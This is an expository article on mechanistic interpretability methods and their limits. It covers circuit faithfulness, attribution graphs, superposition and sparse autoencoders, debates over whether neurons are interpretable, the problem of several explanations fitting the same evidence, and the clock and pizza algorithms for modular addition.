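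Scores can also be much higher or lower than 87% of the full model's performance. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports one circuit whose logit difference was 3.48 times the full model's and another whose logit difference was only 0.07 times the full model's. A score can exceed 1 because ablation may remove components that work against the answer, as the negative name movers do. Errors can also cancel out, so a score close to 1 does not guarantee that the circuit is right.

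*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) objects to papers that offer such scores instead of stating the assumptions behind their causal claims. It asks researchers to state those assumptions, test at least one and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. For the indirect-object circuit, one such assumption is that sentences with three unrelated names remove the information the task needs and nothing else.

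### Evidence for a definite role

Joshi and colleagues sort causal questions into three levels, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. Researchers can ask whether an activation predicts refusal, whether changing it makes refusal more common, or whether changing it would have made the model refuse on a particular occasion when it complied. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. They examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could take about half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. They blame the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than bad experiments, since verbs such as "encodes" can be read in a weaker or stronger sense.

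Questions about a single occasion are easier to answer for a network than for most systems, because an experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. But she still has to decide what else to hold fixed. The name movers seem essential if later heads are held at their usual outputs, but almost unnecessary if those heads can respond to the change. A claim that a component is necessary is therefore ambiguous unless the researcher says what was held fixed.

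To establish a component's role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation it performs, then predicting where and when an intervention will have effects and which later quantities will and won't change. Wang and colleagues' work on the duplicate token and induction heads comes close to this. These heads might send the S-inhibition heads either the identity of the repeated name or the position where it first appeared. If they send the position, replacing their output with that from a sentence where the position differs should disrupt the answer, while using a sentence with a different repeated name in the same position should not. The first replacement produced at least 88% of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves, and the second produced less than 8%. These results suggest that the heads send the position, whereas ablating them would have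 shown only that they matter.

Researchers also need to say which inputs their prediction covers. Joshi and colleagues cite edits that stop working when someone rephrases the prompt, and probes and steering vectors that become unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of text. They trace these failures to experiments that did not separate the possible explanations, for example when every text in a dataset that mentions lying is also deceptive. Even when an experiment separates them, a successful prediction does not show that the researchers have found the only mechanism, because another set of components might produce the same behaviour.

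### Attribution graphs

Tracing one circuit by hand took Wang and colleagues many experiments on a small model. Researchers who study large models now often use attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025. They first train a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of many learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. For a given prompt, they hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at the values they had in the original model, so the features' effects on one another add up. A feature with an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a later feature contributes 1.5 to that feature. The graph shows the largest contributions, from the words of the prompt through the features to the output. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 came from such graphs.

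Using such a graph to draw conclusions about the original model assumes that the substitute computes its answer in the same way. Matching outputs cannot establish this, as the two networks that counted and compared showed. On the prompt being studied, researchers add correction terms for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce, so the match there is uninformative. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it does not explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. To test the assumption that both models compute the answer in the same way, researchers suppress or strengthen a feature's direction in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

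These tests have the same difficulties as any other intervention, including compensation by later layers. However, the substitute's features can span several layers, which Patrawala and colleagues consider an advantage because a feature taken from a single layer's output may describe something that the next layer immediately removes.

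## Which parts a mechanism is made of: neurons or learned features

Attribution graphs describe a model in terms of learned features, whereas Wang and colleagues described GPT-2 small in terms of attention heads. Every claim about a mechanism depends on how the network is divided into parts, because a researcher has to decide what the parts are before she can ablate one or say what it does.

Even Network A, which counts its inputs, can be divided into parts in several ways. The obvious parts are its two hidden neurons. One holds the total, and the other holds the amount by which the total exceeds one.

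A researcher could instead look for directions in the space of hidden activations. The activations are (1, 0) when one input is on and (2, 1) when both are. Since (2, 1) is the sum of (1, 0) and (1, 1), she could call (1, 0) the feature "at least one input is on" and (1, 1) the feature "both inputs are on". The output weights map the first feature to 1 and the second to −1, and the network adds the results.

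She could also divide the weights. Those that lead into the two neurons form a table that is the product of a single column and a single row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

On this view the layer has one component, which adds up the inputs and sends the sum to both neurons.

All three descriptions are correct for on/off inputs, but they lead to different experiments. When both inputs are on, zeroing the second neuron changes the output from 0 to 2, and removing the "both" feature changes it to 1. Removing the weight component leaves the output at 0, but the network then outputs 0 for every other input too.

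Ideally, a mechanism's parts would affect one another only weakly (near-decomposability), so that researchers could study them one at a time. Training doesn't guarantee that such parts exist. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) tried to reconcile the idea of circuits with gradient descent, and came to think that telling where one circuit ends and another begins was the harder problem.

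### The argument for superposition

Interpretability researchers began with neurons. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues, described how InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, recognises a dog's head from its eyes, snout, fur and tongue, and a car from its wheels and windows. But some of the network's neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they responded to seemingly unrelated things. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

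The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. A language model predicts text better if it represents which of many thousands of people, places and subjects a passage is about, and a layer may not have a neuron for each. But any given passage involves very few of them, and features that rarely occur together can overlap without causing many errors.

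For example, two numbers can store three features. Give the features directions in a plane that are 120 degrees apart:

$$f_1=(1,\,0)\qquad f_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)\qquad f_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The stored activation is the sum of the directions of the features present. To read a feature back, a later ReLU neuron takes the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. This gives 1 for the feature's own direction and −0.5 for either of the other two.

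| Features present | Stored activation | Readings for features 1, 2, 3 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings are perfect if one feature is present, too low if two are, and useless if all three are. If each feature is independently present 1% of the time, at least one of the others accompanies it on only about 2% of its appearances, compared with 75% if each is present half the time. The arrangement is therefore worthwhile only for rare features. Larger spaces can hold many more features. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so a network could store many more than 4,096 features with little interference.

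The first of the two stored numbers changes when any of the three features is present, so superposition predicts polysemantic units. But polysemantic units don't imply superposition, because a network can also store two features along the diagonals (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both numbers then respond to both features, even though the features don't interfere and each could have had its own number.

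The example is also about storing features, and it is harder to show that a network can compute more functions than it has neurons. One toy model appeared to compute 100 ReLU functions with 50 neurons. *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced this apparent success to training targets that accidentally mixed the inputs together. The model's advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished when the researchers removed the mixing.

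### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If a model does overlap its features, researchers have to find the directions without knowing in advance what the features are. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on activations recorded from the model. For each activation $h$, it computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=W_d z+b_d$$

The list $z$ has many more entries than $h$. Each entry has its own direction, a column of $W_d$, and the autoencoder rebuilds the activation by adding up these directions in the amounts given by $z$. Training minimises

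$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The left-hand term penalises reconstruction errors, and the right-hand term penalises the total size of the entries of $z$. The number $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. After training, only a few entries are above zero for each token. Researchers then read the texts that activate an entry most strongly and label it, for example as "legal language".

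Attribution graphs replace MLPs with transcoders, a related tool that learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) also trained transcoders to reproduce GPT-2's attention patterns, using about 10 to 20 active features per token for the queries and keys.

The penalty makes descriptions short, but a short description may not match how the network divides up its information. Suppose a network stores colour and shape along separate directions, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another, and every input is a red or blue circle or square. A dictionary with the entries "red", "blue", "circle" and "square" needs two entries for each input, each with a value of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary of the four combinations, such as "red circle", needs one entry with a value of $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation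 perfectly, but training favours the combinations because their penalty is lower.

Patrick Leask, Bart Bussmann and colleagues found evidence of such combinations in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). They trained a second autoencoder on the directions in an existing dictionary, and it broke down a feature for Einstein into features for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". There may be no natural point at which to stop dividing features into smaller ones.

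The dictionary also depends on the random weights the autoencoder starts with. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only these starting weights. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries shared only 30% of their features. Autoencoders trained with the penalty above were more consistent than a newer kind that fixes the number of active entries. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

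The autoencoder reconstructs activations imperfectly, so an explanation based on its dictionary also omits some of what the model's performance depends on. In 2024, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million entries on GPT-4. When they replaced the real activations with its reconstructions, GPT-4 performed only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

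These problems also affect attempts to measure superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) measures it using a sparse autoencoder. If the autoencoder splits one feature into five, or merges five into one, the measured amount of superposition will change even though the network has not. Features that are easy to label don't make the measurement reliable, since autoencoders can produce readable features even from networks with random weights.

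### Dividing up the weights

Researchers have also tried dividing the weights, as in the one-component description of Network A. Lucius Bushnaq, Dan Braun and Lee Sharkey described one such method in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). It writes each table of weights as a sum of simple components,

$$W=\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

Each component measures how far its input lies along the direction $v_c$ and writes a proportional amount along $u_c$. Training requires the components to add up to the original weights. It also estimates how important each component is for each input, pushes these estimates down, and requires the output to stay the same when the less important components are scaled down by random amounts. A component that matters for few inputs can then serve as part of the mechanisms behind the network's outputs on those inputs.

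This method has an advantage over a dictionary of activations because its components describe what the network does to its inputs, not only what it stores. The training also includes ablation. But the researcher still chooses how simple a component must be and how heavily to penalise using many of them. Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they already knew.

### Rereading the original evidence

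In October 2026, Cammarata, who had helped introduce the evidence for superposition, withdrew it. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the early examples.

They had interpreted the cat-and-car neuron with feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image's pixels to make a neuron's activation as large as possible. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026), a Chinese article about the essay, this misled them because the training photographs include so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in the generated images. Cammarata's team then kept the program closer to the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked for what lowers its activation most. They found that the neuron responds to V shapes, including a fox's pointed face,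 the front of a car and the spray from a fireboat, and that round things, such as balls and wheels, lower its activation.

*Zoom In* illustrated superposition with a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread its output across unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah took this to mean that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to Leiphone, the supposed dog neurons respond to any symmetrical object that faces the camera. *Zoom In* showed no other such circuit, and Cammarata knows of none published elsewhere.

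Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with design changes that were originally meant to help deep networks learn. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were in the new version, which had the same size and training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly interpretable. In smaller versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while in larger ones, different neurons specialised in different kinds. Researchers had expected smaller networks to combine unrelated things, based on the superposition hypothesis.

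In a harsher test that Leiphone describes, Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable but broader than before. For example, one neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems, because the argument for superposition applies to rare features, and almost every photograph contains curves.

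The new design might also have removed superposition from the old one, so Cammarata also retrained the original design and followed its least legible neurons through training. Their responses seemed to spread step by step to related things, a pattern the essay calls recursive generalization. In a language model, one neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages might think the neuron detected two unrelated things.

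### Neurons in recent language models

Language models had seemed even less promising than image models. In 2023, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a one-layer model for interpretability on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron got 0. That year, in a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI, about 1.7% of neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a more recent open-weight model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles mainly do one thing, though they often respond to a few closely related things as well. About 7% do two related things, and Cammarata's team does not yet understand the other 2% to 4%.

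A "pole" is one sign of a neuron's activation. In many current models, a neuron multiplies two weighted sums together after passing one of them through a smooth version of ReLU, so its activation can be negative. The neuron adds its activation times a fixed vector $w$ to the residual stream, which pushes the stream towards $w$ when the activation is positive and away from $w$ when it is negative. Counting poles separately makes sense if the two signs do different jobs, but a neuron with one job for each sign then counts as two clean poles.

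Cammarata describes the audits as preliminary and says the figure depends on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. An automated tool had also reported unrelated functions for this neuron, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat", a connection the tool missed because it used only the preceding words.

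In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero in each run, the loss rose by 2.9%. A rise of that size from 2 to about 2.06, for example, would mean that the model typically gave the right token about 6% less probability. Most of what these neurons contribute to ordinary predictions therefore comes from their strongest activations.

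They then examined how many roles each neuron has. For each neuron's strong activations, they traced which earlier neurons had activated it and which later ones used its output, then grouped the cases with similar connections. Most neurons had a single group or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. A neuron for Colorado was also occasionally used for tornadoes. Grouping by connections gives better evidence about a neuron's role than checking whether the texts that activate it look alike, because the same connections may be used for texts that look different.

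AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a description of each. Using these descriptions, another model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. When Tigges and colleagues removed a neuron and replaced its activations with ones simulated from its description, they recovered 73% of the performance that such a simulation could have restored.

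The 95% figure is the easiest of these results to overinterpret. If a neuron fires strongly on only 1% of passages, most of the model's predicted firings could still be false alarms, as with the deception feature. Random text is also an easy comparison, because a description such as "Colorado" will seldom match a random passage. Telling Colorado from Utah would better test the description's precision. The passages written from the descriptions are stronger evidence, because a vague description would be a poor guide for writing them.

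Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning more than one thing. They found that descriptions are most accurate for the strongest activations, which are also the ones the model depends on most. Weak activations could still matter in combination, or on unusual inputs that have little effect on average loss. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one reason for studying mechanisms was to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Ordinary text may contain few such situations.

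### A smaller share of a larger number

The sparsity results came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models of 270 million to 35 billion weights, six of them mixtures of experts. It reversed the procedure by allowing the loss to rise by 2.9% and measuring how many neurons each model had to keep per token.

In all four families of ordinary models, the larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it still needed many more of them.

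| Family | Smallest and largest model (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million, 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion, 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion, 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion, 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Nobody can read 286,000 descriptions to understand one word of output. But the count may overstate the difficulty, because it covers everything the model needs to make its full prediction. Explaining one behaviour may take far fewer neurons. inneratom-ai cite work from November 2025 in which the research organisation Transluce built sparse, faithful circuits from neurons.

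The test also showed that the original figure of 7.8% was too low. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, which Tigges and colleagues left intact and did not count. When inneratom-ai counted it, the model was keeping about 18% of its active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed 12% to stay within the same loss.

Neurons in mixtures of experts may also look cleaner because the router limits which tokens they receive. A neuron that receives only tokens about chemistry, for example, has little chance to respond to anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens into groups with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They had not yet tried this on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less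 on the token.

### Superposition in the residual stream

Readable neurons do not rule out superposition elsewhere in the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects that a well-trained transformer with no spare capacity will use something like superposition in the residual stream but not in its MLP neurons.

The residual stream needs compression more than the neurons do. In Llama 3.1 8B, each layer has 14,336 MLP neurons, and all 32 layers write to a stream of only 4,096 numbers. Features can overlap there because a neuron that reads from the stream can filter out small readings, as the ReLU did in the three-feature example. Linsefors argues that if features also overlapped in the neurons, there would be too much interference, and correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. VPD, a recent method for dividing up weights, also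 found fewer active components in the MLPs than there were neurons. If the neurons were computing many more functions than their number, we would expect more components than neurons, provided that the method finds all the components.

This position is compatible with much of what Cammarata reports. It also explains why a researcher might be able to read neurons one at a time within an MLP but still have to look for directions to learn what the residual stream carries between layers.

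### What counts as one concept

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) proposes judging a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and on an unrelated prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron fires does not mention the name they share. The neuron makes the token "John" more likely in both cases, so it has a single function when classified by its output, even though it is polysemantic when classified by its inputs.

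Researchers in Anthropic's fellows programme found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also found that models usually recall a fact through many neurons, most of which represent concepts related to it. A fact can therefore be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

Many neurons look simpler when judged by their output, but their output does not explain why they fire. To predict when the "John" neuron will be active, a researcher still needs to know which shared property of the two prompts the network responds to. Describing that property only as "cases where John comes next" gives the result but not how earlier layers reached it.

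Recursive generalization raises a similar difficulty. Leiphone describes a neuron that first responded to rapeseed flowers, spread to yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ended up responding to broccoli. Each step makes sense, but with enough steps a person can link almost any two things. The explanation is more convincing if the steps appeared in that order during training, as Cammarata reports, than if someone worked them out afterwards from the neuron's final behaviour.

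In objections that MIT Technology Review reported in October, other researchers mostly questioned how much follows from readable neurons. According to Newsroom America's summary of that coverage, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but not a significant update to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of leading models' inner workings. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and said it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

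Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. A person could know 90% of the words in a legal contract without understanding what it commits anyone to. Similarly, labels for neurons don't explain how the neurons work together or what the attention heads do. Potts wrote before Tigges and colleagues published their results, which answer part of the complaint about hunches but not the one about the underlying problems.

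A blind labelling study could settle whether the 90% estimate is right. Judges would need fixed rules for what counts as one concept, and would not be told which examples come from a real neuron and which combine the activations of two unrelated neurons. If they found a single theme in the combinations nearly as often as in the real neurons, the estimate would mainly measure how good people are at finding connections. inneratom-ai plan a labelling study of this claim but have not published results.

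One way to assess whether neurons are the right parts is to compare how well they perform in practice. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A fairer test of explanation would use neurons, autoencoder features and weight components to explain the same behaviour with the same number of parts, then compare how well each explanation predicts the results of new interventions. The best choice may well depend on the behaviour and on where in the network researchers look.

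## When several mechanisms fit the same evidence

Explanations based on neurons, features and weight components could all predict the effects of every intervention equally well. Researchers call it non-identifiability when incompatible explanations fit all the evidence and the accepted standards for judging explanations give no reason to prefer one. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if enough data would determine the values of its parameters.

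Several mechanisms can fit the same evidence in three ways. Two networks may behave alike but work differently, as the counting and comparing networks did when given on/off inputs. Within one network, several circuits may each reproduce the behaviour. Researchers who agree on the circuit may still interpret it as implementing different algorithms. Looking inside can settle which of two networks someone has, but the other two ambiguities appear only after doing so.

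### Two algorithms in one small circuit

Network A, the counting network, can be read in two ways if any output above one half counts as "yes". In the arithmetical reading, the first neuron holds the total of the inputs, the second holds the excess over one, and the network subtracts twice the excess from the total. In the logical reading, the first neuron stands for "at least one input is on", the second stands for "both are on", and the network outputs "yes" if at least one input is on but not both. The first neuron distinguishes one input from two only in the arithmetical reading.

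Researchers test such descriptions using causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its variables corresponds to some of the network's activations, and changing a variable has the same result as changing the corresponding activations. The usual measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The experimenter picks a base input $b$ and a source input $s$. She runs the algorithm on $b$, but gives one variable $V$ the value it has on $s$. She then does the same in the network with the corresponding activations $H$. With $N$ possible inputs, the score is the share of pairs on which the outputs agree:

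$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{b,\,s}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{Alg}(b;\,V\leftarrow V(s))=\mathrm{Net}(b;\,H\leftarrow H(s))\big]$$

For example, if the base is (1, 1), the source is (1, 0), and the experimenter swaps the second neuron's activation, the hidden neurons hold 2 and 0. Network A then outputs 2, which counts as yes, and the arithmetical description also gives 2. In the logical description, "at least one" is still true and "both" is now false, so the answer is also yes. Both descriptions agree with the network's yes/no answer on all 16 pairs of on/off inputs, whichever neuron the experimenter swaps, so both have an IIA of 1. Comparing exact outputs would distinguish them, because the logical description predicts 1 where the network produces 2.

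### Counting every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) measured how often several mechanisms fit the same evidence. They trained networks on the same task, XOR. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, was small enough for them to list all its possible circuits.

They tested two strategies that researchers use on larger models. In the circuit-first strategy, they tried every way of deleting neurons and connections and kept each remaining circuit that still answered perfectly. For each circuit, they then listed every assignment of logic gates to its neurons that was consistent with the activations. In the algorithm-first strategy, they started from a candidate algorithm and searched for groups of neurons that matched its variables with an IIA of 1.

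The circuit-first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent labellings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. The algorithm-first search covered only two candidate algorithms. Both fitted perfectly, and together they matched the network in 159 ways.

A circuit from another of their networks, which had 24 labellings, shows how these counts arise. One of its first-layer neurons was most active when neither input was on, less active when one was, and least active when both were. A logic gate has only two values, so a researcher has to group the middle level with one of the others. The neuron means "not both" if she groups it with the highest level and "neither" if she groups it with the lowest. Another neuron in that layer allowed the same choice, and the two could exchange roles.

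Other labellings differed only in cases that never occur. In one, the output neuron turned on whenever a neuron for "the inputs match" was off. In another, a neuron for "the inputs are not both on" also had to be on. These rules disagree only when the inputs differ and are both on, which is impossible.

Some of this ambiguity results from allowing only logic gates as labels. A researcher who could write "this neuron counts the inputs" would not have to choose between "not both" and "neither". The test for circuits was also lenient, since it required only that a circuit could do the task alone. Wang and colleagues' completeness test, which removes the same parts from the circuit and the full model, might have excluded many of the 85. But the algorithm-first search used interventions and still found ties.

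As Méloux and colleagues widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had exactly one circuit-first explanation, and fewer than 2% had exactly one algorithm-first match. These counts are too low, because the researchers skipped the densest circuits to save time. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates.

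They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 circuits there that reproduced those layers' results. Each of these forms a circuit for the whole network when joined to the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can extract circuits repeatedly and compare them. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this with five Pythia models of 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The models had to continue a repeated sequence, for example by predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers used tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They extracted three circuits for each model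 and condition, 75 in all, with an automated method that removes the connections whose removal matters least.

The researchers concluded that the method had picked different samples from a set of interchangeable circuits. The circuits looked specialised because those for different bands contained different connections and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that the method had selected for only one band also improved performance on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between rare and common tokens also left the computation intact.

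A test that cannot detect different mechanisms would give the same result, so the researchers built a control. They trained small transformers to copy from the prompt when given one cue and to answer from memory when given another. Ablations showed that six of these models used different components for the two rules. In those six, the same tests detected differences in both structure and function.

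The result also depended on how they tested a circuit. When they kept whole components, as Wang and colleagues did, instead of only the connections that the search selected, apparent accuracy rose by as much as 85 percentage points and they could no longer see the differences between circuits. They did not examine individual token positions or features within a component, where specialisation could still exist.

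Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached a less reassuring result with GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. To test whether two competent analysts would write the same technical documentation for a regulator, Mahale kept the model and task fixed and varied seven choices, including the search method, the kind of ablation and the score. All the options came from published work. A fixed rule turned each circuit into a statement of its size and whether it lay mainly in early, middle or late layers.

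Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold. Two of these combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, produced by 41.1% of them, described a large circuit mainly in early layers, and the next most common, produced by 28.5%, described a small circuit mainly in late layers. Among pairs that used the same score, 59.4% disagreed. When Mahale ignored size in the statements and compared only circuits of equal size, 27.1% of pairs still disagreed.

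The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. They weren't interchangeable in function either, scoring 0.015 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used one extraction method, changed the input tokens, and tested whether each circuit worked on the other tokens, whereas Mahale changed the method, so the circuits had met different standards. About half of Mahale's circuits were selected using comprehensiveness, which measures how much damage removing a circuit does. A circuit can be necessary in this sense without being able to do the task alone. About a third had only 10 of the model's 32,491 connections, and the smallest circuits differed most in function. Two small fragments of one mechanism could easily fail in different ways.

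The early-layer and late-layer statements may also be partial descriptions of the same mechanism, since the circuit that Wang and colleagues found runs from heads that detect the repeated name to heads near the output that copy the other name. That would not help a regulator who received only one of the statements, but it would mean that Mahale's figures measure how much analysts would disagree, not how many mechanisms GPT-2 has.

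### How many neurons a demonstration needs

A similar question arises when altering a group of neurons changes a model's answer, because other groups might change it too. Goodfire removed 18 neurons related to "The Lion King" from Qwen3-32B, and the model's answer to a riddle changed from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons had little effect. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) investigated whether such a group is the only one that works, using small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families. Each group had 12 neurons, so Yavuz could test all 4,096 of its subsets.

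The questions had two steps, such as finding the main character of a film and then that character's enemy. Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of random neurons never did. On the Lion King question, four neurons were enough in Qwen, seven in Gemma and eight in Llama. In 17 of the 28 cases, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change the model's preference.

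The neurons' effects roughly added up, so separate subsets could each push the model past the point where its preference changed, even if the model had only one mechanism. This would also explain why separate subsets were more common when the model was unsure (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

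A second experiment shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual checks without carrying the relevant information. Setting 12 neurons in Qwen to zero reduced its preference for the right capital by 27%, and the same neurons mattered for new questions. But replacing their activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because the activations were nearly constant. The model's preference depended on the neurons being active, though there was no evidence that they carried the name of a country or city.

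### Clocks and pizzas

Networks trained on the same task can also learn different algorithms. The best-studied case is modular addition, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 10 + 3 = 1 when there are 12 hours. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer solves this task by placing each number on a circle and adding angles. Later, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add numbers modulo 59 and found that a similar network uses the circle differently.

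Both algorithms begin by turning a number $a$ into a point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$, where $w$ sets the spacing around the circle. The clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two points together to get the angle of $a+b$. Its score for a candidate answer $c$ is

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points instead. On a 12-hour dial, 2 + 4 and 1 + 5 both make 6, and both midpoints lie in the direction of 3. The pair 8 and 10 also makes 6, because 18 is 6 hours past 12, and its midpoint lies in the direction of 9. All pairs that make 6 therefore have midpoints on the line through 3 and 9, and doubling the angle of either direction gives 6. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around these lines look like pizza slices. The score is

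$$Q_{\text{pizza}}=\big|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the circle. For 12 and 6, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the centre itself, so the algorithm cannot determine which line it is on.

This gave Zhong and colleagues a way to tell the algorithms apart. The score of the right answer depended strongly on the difference between the two numbers in a network with fixed attention, but not in one with ordinary attention. When they kept only one of the fixed-attention network's circles, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. Accuracy fell to 32.8% with one circle but was 91.4% with three. The network uses several circles with different spacings, so numbers that are nearly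 opposite on one circle may be closer on another.

The researchers also found networks that ran several imperfect pizza algorithms side by side, and others that did not use circles at all. Small changes in a network's width or the strength of its attention could change which algorithm it used.

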